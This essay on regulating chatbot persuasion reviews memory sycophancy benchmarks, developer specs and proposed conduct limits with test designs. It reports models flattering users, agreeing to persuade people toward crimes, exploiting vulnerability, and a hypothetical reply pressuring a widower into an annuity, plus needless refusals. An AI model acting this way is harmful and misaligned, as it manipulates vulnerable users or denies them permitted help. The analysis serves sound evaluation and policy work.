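*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models keep saved memories from distorting their answers. In 200 synthetic cases where the user's saved beliefs had no bearing on the correct answer, the median model was sycophantic 97% of the time. In another 200, where the question concerned a different part of the user's life from some of the memories, the median failure rate was 53%. For example, memories about education often leaked into answers about health. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so these aren't everyday failure rates.

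They also included 100 cases in which a good answer depended on the memory, since a model could otherwise pass by ignoring all memories of the user. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the harmful cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. New York's limit on using children's past disclosures does not distinguish between harmful and helpful uses. A developer should test for both.

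Bensal and colleagues tested remedies less drastic than forgetting, including saving the chatbot's side of the conversation along with the user's and storing a summary instead of isolated notes. Both changes reduced sycophancy in the one system the researchers modified, which still recalled facts at least as well as the existing memory systems. The test conversations were all synthetic, so the benefit to real users is unknown. But the changes are simple and don't require retraining the model, so it is hard to defend a memory system that records a user's mistake without the correction.

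## What limits on a model's behaviour would follow

Before a developer can penalise bad influence in training, it has to decide what counts as bad. Several of the largest developers have published documents relevant to this decision, though the documents differ a good deal in how directly they address a model talking to one person.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. The model must follow "root" rules whatever anyone tells it, but operators (whom the document calls "developers") or users can change many of the others. One root rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. Under this rule, the model may not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though it may write a candidate's speech for a general audience.

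OpenAI applies the rule even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father who is leaning towards Candidate X asks the model to change his view. OpenAI wants the model to offer neutral information on the subjects he cares about, along with the arguments that supporters of Candidate Y generally make. The model would break the rules if it refused, or if it built an argument around his concerns. If it allowed the second, anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. By contrast, a user who writes only that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind should get a straightforward case for taxes.

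The experiments on persuasion give this rule rather weak support. Knowing a voter's profile added little or nothing to a message's effect, so the speech OpenAI allows may persuade people about as much as the tailored argument it forbids. Under the rule, the father also gets a less useful answer than he asked for. The ban on the neighbour's letter is easier to defend, because exploiting someone's insecurities is objectionable even when it doesn't work. OpenAI calls its approach cautious and says it is looking for ways to allow more. It updated the Spec in August 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions teenagers and false premises but no change to the political rule.

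Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. According to Lawfare, it sets out high-level values meant to guide the model's responses in general. Such values can cover a case nobody foresaw, but they are harder to test than a worked example, because two testers may disagree about whether a reply breached them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. A model reaches the threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe additional harm is the likely result. For some other dangers, such as biological weapons, the framework also has a lower level that covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation. A chatbot that talked one man out of going to hospital would fall far below the threshold.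 That is reasonable for a document about severe risks, but it makes the framework a poor guide to single conversations. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

OpenAI downgraded the risk of persuasion in its safety framework in April 2025. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, but an anonymous safety researcher disagreed, arguing that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion and that the risk is hard to evaluate before release. Terms of service may well be enough for a customer who misuses a model, but they don't address a model that flatters people without a customer telling it to.

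Models also don't always follow the rules their developers write. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target rather than an account of how its models already behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, mainly by having each company's own model judge whether the replies followed that company's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier Claude constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are old now, and a judge from the same company may share the tested model's blind spots. But the result is a good reason to write each limit so that someone outside the company could test it.

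### Encouraging serious harm

The lawsuits and experiments suggest seven limits. The most obvious is that a model should never encourage anyone to do serious harm. People who think a chatbot's encouragement should be treated like a person's will want this limit most, but even Tone and Barthold leave room for liability when a model actively helps with a robbery or a suicide.

OpenAI has root rules against encouraging crime or self-harm. It also wants the model to refuse a user who has stated a criminal purpose, even if the model would give someone else the same facts. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who only asks for the figure, but refuses a user who says he is building the bomb and needs to buy enough explosive, although both requests involve the same school geometry. The federal statute on bomb-making instructions makes a similar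 distinction.

A model can refuse to encourage harm and still talk with the user. If a user writes that he wants to shoot someone, OpenAI prefers a reply that suggests talking to someone he trusts, and it counts a bare refusal as a minor fault. A model could therefore agree with a user that his landlord behaved badly and still tell him not to burn the landlord's van.

The limit is hardest to apply in role-play, because OpenAI wants its models to play along with fiction, and a character in a novelist's scene can urge another character to start a fire. The limit should apply once the model's words bear on the user's own plans. Sewell Setzer's last exchange with a chatbot suggests that this can happen without either side breaking character. A tester could run two role-plays that end with the same ambiguous promise to "come home" tonight. In only one of them, the user would have said earlier,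 out of character, that he wants to die. The model should drop the role in that conversation and stay in it in the other.

A test that uses only direct requests can miss harmful behaviour. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes a test from August 2025 that asks models to persuade people on topics ranging from whether cake is better than pie to whether to join a terrorist group. Leading models refused virtually every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily complied when asked to persuade other people to commit it. When the test was repeated, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. Most of the lawsuits don't involve a request to persuade anyone, so developers also need test scripts in which a user gradually reveals a plan and looks for agreement.

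Developers need many of these scripts. If a model encourages harm in one of every thousand such conversations, a test of 500 will miss the problem about 61% of the time. A developer would have to run about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Using what people disclose

A model that knows a user is grieving should be able to write more gently, but it should not use the grief to close a sale. More generally, a model may use what a user tells it to tailor its help, but not to add pressure. This limit comes mainly from the adviser view and its duty of loyalty. The free speech view supports it much less, since the lawyer in *Shapero* also chose his readers because of a painful fact about them.

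Suppose a man has asked a chatbot to help him stop smoking and has mentioned his daughter's asthma. One night he writes that he is about to buy cigarettes, and the chatbot reminds him of his daughter. The reply uses what he disclosed to put emotional pressure on him, but it seems fine because he chose the goal and asked for help with it. The same reply would be much harder to defend if a company selling nicotine gum had told the chatbot to bring up the daughter whenever sales were slow.

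The natural test is to send the same request from users who differ only in vulnerability. OpenAI's fairness rule includes a small version of this, under which a model should give the same geometry proof the same mark whatever the student's name is. Testing for pressure is harder because the replies should differ somewhat. A widow should get a kinder answer than a banker, so the tester has to compare how much pressure each reply applies, not just how similar the replies are. The test also needs a maximum acceptable rate of pressure, since a model that pressured everybody equally would otherwise pass. It should also vary harmless details, because Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit people based on their favourite colour.

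To measure pressure, it would be more useful to look for particular persuasive techniques than to count them all, since nearly every chatbot reply contains one. Poungpeth and colleagues found that people on Reddit sometimes used threats and time pressure, which models used rarely or not at all, so a model that started telling lonely users to decide tonight would stand out. Labelling the techniques is still difficult. The study's two expert annotators agreed well overall, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their score fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they often disagreed about the rarer ones.

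Google DeepMind (2026) describes a fuller design that includes real people. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned the participants to a baseline without AI, "explicit steering" or "non-explicit steering", and then measured their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The underlying study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and gives participants decisions with real stakes. It measures both how often a model shows signs of manipulation and whether people's beliefs and choices change. For a limit on conduct, how often the model tries to manipulate people matters more, because it shouldn't exploit someone's loneliness even if the attempt fails.

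### Hidden aims and conflicts of interest

A model should not hide a persuasive aim from the user. On the adviser view, this is part of being loyal to the user. The limit is also fairly easy to defend on the free speech view, which allows rules on disclosure and misleading advertising.

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. If a user who is short of money and needs only light help asks about a paid plan, the model should say that the free one may be enough. OpenAI gives users much less protection from an operator's aims. An operator can have the model steer customers to the operator's products, or argue against affirmative action as if that were the model's own opinion, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know. It does tell models not to mislead users by quietly applying an operator's instructions, but it exempts instructions marked confidential. This exemption is too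 wide. Even if an operator has good reasons to keep the wording of its instructions private, it has hardly any good reason to hide that its assistant is selling something.

People are bad at spotting such aims for themselves. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which users often failed to notice personalised ads in chatbot replies unless the chatbot disclosed them. Disclosure made users trust the chatbot less, which gives companies a commercial reason not to disclose the ads. Labelling a reply as AI-written is not enough, because it doesn't tell users that the reply contains an ad. Nor does knowing that AI made an ad always put people off. In the paper's own experiment with 800 people, participants preferred AI-generated ads to human ones 59.1% of the time, and 29.4% of participants chose the AI ad knowing that AI had made it. Those ads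 used general appeals, such as authority and consensus. In an earlier study, AI ads written for a reader's personality did only about as well as human ones, so a rule that covered only personalised ads would miss much of the persuasion that works.

A health insurer's app might encourage people to take a daily walk because fitter customers cost less. The advice is good and most users would probably be glad of it, but the company should still say why it gives it, since that takes one sentence. A tester could ask the model partway through a conversation who benefits if the user follows its suggestion, and check the answer against the operator's instructions. Testers could also show transcripts to ordinary readers and ask what the assistant was steering the user towards, which would catch undisclosed aims.

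The adviser view also requires advice to include reasonable alternatives and disclose conflicts of interest. If a mortgage company's assistant offers to find the best loan for a customer, it should say that it searches only its own company's loans and that others may be cheaper. A shoe shop's assistant that makes no such offer needn't recommend a cheaper shop. A tester could check whether a model presents sales pitches as advice by giving it two sets of operator instructions that describe the same two products and differ only in which one earns the higher commission. The model fails if its recommendation follows the commission.

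### Sending the user to someone else

When the stakes are high, a model should direct the user to a person who can examine them, act for them or stay with them. The adviser view supports this because a competent adviser knows when to refer a client, and the product view supports it because a referral is a kind of warning.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles Scott Winters's case. A user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The model should explain the usual cause and tell the user to see a doctor if the symptoms are sudden, frequent or severe. A reply that only names the condition, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Winters, is a violation.

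A referral can also be a way of getting rid of a user. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model gives a suicidal user little more than a statement that it isn't a therapist, advice to find one and a hotline number. OpenAI doesn't want the model to take over either. If someone is hanging around outside a user's home, the model should tell the user to call the emergency services, not announce that it is calling the police itself.

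A borderline case is a user who has already seen several doctors and felt dismissed by all of them. Repeating "see a doctor" to him is nearly useless. The model could help him write a one-page history, suggest what kind of specialist to ask for, and tell him which symptoms mean he should go to hospital right away. To test this limit, someone could write conversations in which a user with clear signs of an emergency rejects the referral three times, and check whether the model stops recommending care. The tests should also include plenty of ordinary headaches, because users will soon ignore a model that sends everyone to hospital.

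### The two-hundredth message

A model should apply the same standard late in a conversation as at the start. ChatGPT allegedly failed to do this with Winters. This limit fits the product view particularly well, because a safeguard that weakens with use is a familiar kind of defect.

Part of the problem is technical. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the service cuts parts of it and tends to keep the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know what was cut. A man who mentioned a hospital stay in his third message might assume the model still takes it into account.

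A tester can put the same dangerous message at the second turn of one conversation and at the two-hundredth turn of another, otherwise harmless one. If the model refers the user to a doctor in 95% of the short conversations and 60% of the long ones, the developer has a specific problem to fix. A separate test should put the crucial disclosure near the beginning of a conversation and the risky question near the end.

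A model can apply the same standard throughout a conversation and still respond differently depending on what came before. After an hour of dark jokes about office life, a remark about murdering the boss is probably another joke, and a model that ignored the earlier messages would misread it. The model should use those messages to interpret what the user means, without becoming more willing to encourage an actual murder.

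### What an operator may not ask for

A model should refuse when an operator instructs it to exploit a user's weaknesses. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and no operator can override this promise because it is a root rule. Its more specific protections are weaker. For example, an operator can explicitly switch off the rule against sycophancy, which has only user-level authority. This does no harm in a comedy app, but it is dangerous when the app serves people in distress.

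OpenAI gives operators broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. Operators may well lose business if their assistant refuses to discuss anything useful. They are much less likely to lose business by instructing it to exploit users, because users can't see the instruction and exploiting lonely customers may earn the operator more money.

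All four views give some support to this limit, since none of them protects an operator that coaches burglars or lies to make a sale. The EU already bans some exploitation of vulnerable users. Instructions that are lawful and sometimes helpful are more difficult. An insurer might tell its assistant to mention life cover whenever a customer mentions a death in the family. Some customers would want to know, but raising it in the same reply as the condolences uses their grief to sell. The model could reasonably wait until the customer asked about money.

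A tester could give the model a series of increasingly harmful instructions, from "be enthusiastic about our products" to an instruction to tell lonely customers that the assistant will miss them unless they subscribe. The series should include euphemisms, such as "prioritise customers with high emotional engagement", because few operators will explicitly tell a model to exploit lonely people.

### A lonely customer with retirement savings

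Suppose Walter is 71, his wife died in the spring, and he has $200,000 in a savings account. He opens the chat window of a company that sells annuities, which turn savings into a regular income, and asks what he should do with the money. He adds that the house is very quiet now and that it's nice to have someone to talk to. If he put all his savings into the annuity, he would pay 2% a year, or about $4,000, compared with 0.2%, or $400, for a simple index fund. Withdrawing it all in the first year would cost him an 8% penalty, or about $16,000. The annuity isn't necessarily a bad purchase, because it guarantees an income and the fund doesn't.

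If the assistant only informed Walter, it would express sympathy about his wife, explain how the annuity works, give him these figures, mention that it sells only this company's products, and leave the decision to him. Such a reply is acceptable under all four views. Its weakness is that Walter may not know which facts matter in his case.

To advise Walter, the assistant would first ask about his pension, debts and any large expenses coming up. On learning that his roof needs replacing, it might recommend keeping plenty in savings and considering the annuity for only part of the rest. It would name the index fund as a cheaper alternative, say that the company profits if he buys the annuity, and suggest going through the figures with his daughter or an independent adviser before he signs. This is much more useful to Walter, but it is also the kind of personal advice that *Lowe v. SEC* left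 open to regulation, so the operator might need a licence to offer it and would probably have a duty to advise him competently.

OpenAI's default falls between these two replies. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI wants the model not to answer directly, but to mention that index funds suit most people better than single stocks, suggest a licensed professional, and offer to set out both sides. An operator can change this default and tell the model not to bring up competitors, so Walter might never hear about the index fund.

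In a third reply, the model might tell Walter that it has loved getting to know him and that people who live alone often put off such decisions and regret it. It might add that his daughter is busy with her own life, but that he and the model could finish the form together tonight, and that it would be there every evening to talk about his plan. Everything the model says about the annuity could be true.

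On the adviser view, this is clearly disloyal. A human salesman who said the same might not have to pay damages, but Walter could try to cancel the contract for undue influence. The late hour, the hurry and the lack of independent advice are all warning signs from *Odorizzi*. Even the free speech view leaves some room for a rule here, because this is a high-pressure sales pitch, as in *Ohralik*. OpenAI's root rule on respecting real-world ties should prohibit the remark about his daughter, whatever the operator wants.

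The product view offers the most practical way to catch it. A tester could send Walter's question 500 times with the sentence about the quiet house and 500 times without it. If 30 replies pressed him to decide that evening when the sentence was included, and only 6 did when it was left out, the gap would be too large to put down to chance. The developer would then know that the model had learned to push lonely people harder, even if no operator had asked it to.

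### What the limits would cost

Each of these limits will sometimes stop a model from doing something useful. OpenAI plainly worries about this, since it marks needless refusals as violations throughout the Spec, such as when a model asked about buying a stock says only that it isn't a financial adviser.

Paternalism is harder to avoid, because the model has to guess who is vulnerable. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The model is supposed to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, which is probably right for this user. But a model that applies this lesson too broadly will respond the same way to a student who stayed up to finish her exams and wants to see the Northern Lights, when it should just find her the flights.

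Caution also makes replies bland. When a user says she isn't sure she likes her boyfriend any more and asks whether to leave him, OpenAI wants the model to help her think rather than answer for her. That is wise when the model has only one sentence of evidence. But after she has spent an hour describing how he treats her, a good friend would say what they thought, and replying "only you can decide" may be a way of avoiding the question.

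Some persuasion does people good, as in Costello and colleagues' conversations with believers in conspiracy theories. By default, OpenAI lets a model explain that a theory lacks evidence but tells it not to try to persuade the user unless the user asks. A rule like that would prevent many of those conversations, while the seven limits would allow them as long as the purpose is disclosed and the chatbot argues from evidence without exploiting the person's fears.

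Developers can measure most of these drawbacks alongside the benefits. They should pair each test conversation about a real danger with a similar but harmless one, such as a suicidal user's request with a novelist's, and publish the failure rates for both. A company that reports only how often its model refuses dangerous requests can easily improve its score by making the model refuse harmless ones too.

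### Which limits the four views share

Supporters of broad free speech protection have no reason to object if a developer adopts all seven limits voluntarily. They disagree with the others when a legislature or court makes a limit compulsory.

| Limit | Strongest support | How far the free speech view could accept it as law |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement of serious harm | Encouragement should count as a person's would | For deliberate encouragement of a specific crime, or practical help |
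| Disclosures not used as pressure | Adviser | Perhaps in selling |
| No hidden persuasive aim | Adviser | Where hiding it misleads a customer |
| Alternatives and conflicts of interest | Adviser | Conflicts, perhaps; alternatives, mostly not |
| Referral when stakes are high | Adviser and product | A standard notice, perhaps |
| Same standard late in a conversation | Product | Only for limits it already accepts |
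| Refusing operators who exploit weaknesses | All except free speech | Where the operator is committing fraud or another crime |

A fairly small set of legal limits is therefore compatible with all four views. A model shouldn't urge a user to commit a specific crime or help with it, deceive customers about what it is selling, or carry out an operator's fraud. The views still differ on whose intention matters. It is less clear whether the limits should cover encouraging suicide, though the views differ less about children than about adults.

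The requirement to keep the same standard late in a conversation follows mostly from the other limits rather than from the product view. Anyone who accepts that a model shouldn't encourage a crime at message two has no obvious reason to allow it at message two hundred. The product view mainly adds a duty to test whether the model behaves differently late in a conversation.

The limit on using what users disclose to pressure them depends much more on a single view. Friends and salesmen appeal to people's loneliness all the time, usually without legal consequences, so comparing the chatbot to a person gives this limit little support. Under the product view, one can show that a model pushes lonely users harder, but nobody can sue without an injury. Only the adviser view explains why the pressure wrongs Walter even if the annuity turns out well. The requirement to volunteer alternatives also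 depends on the adviser view, but a company that openly sells its own products can fairly say that it never offered to be anyone's adviser.
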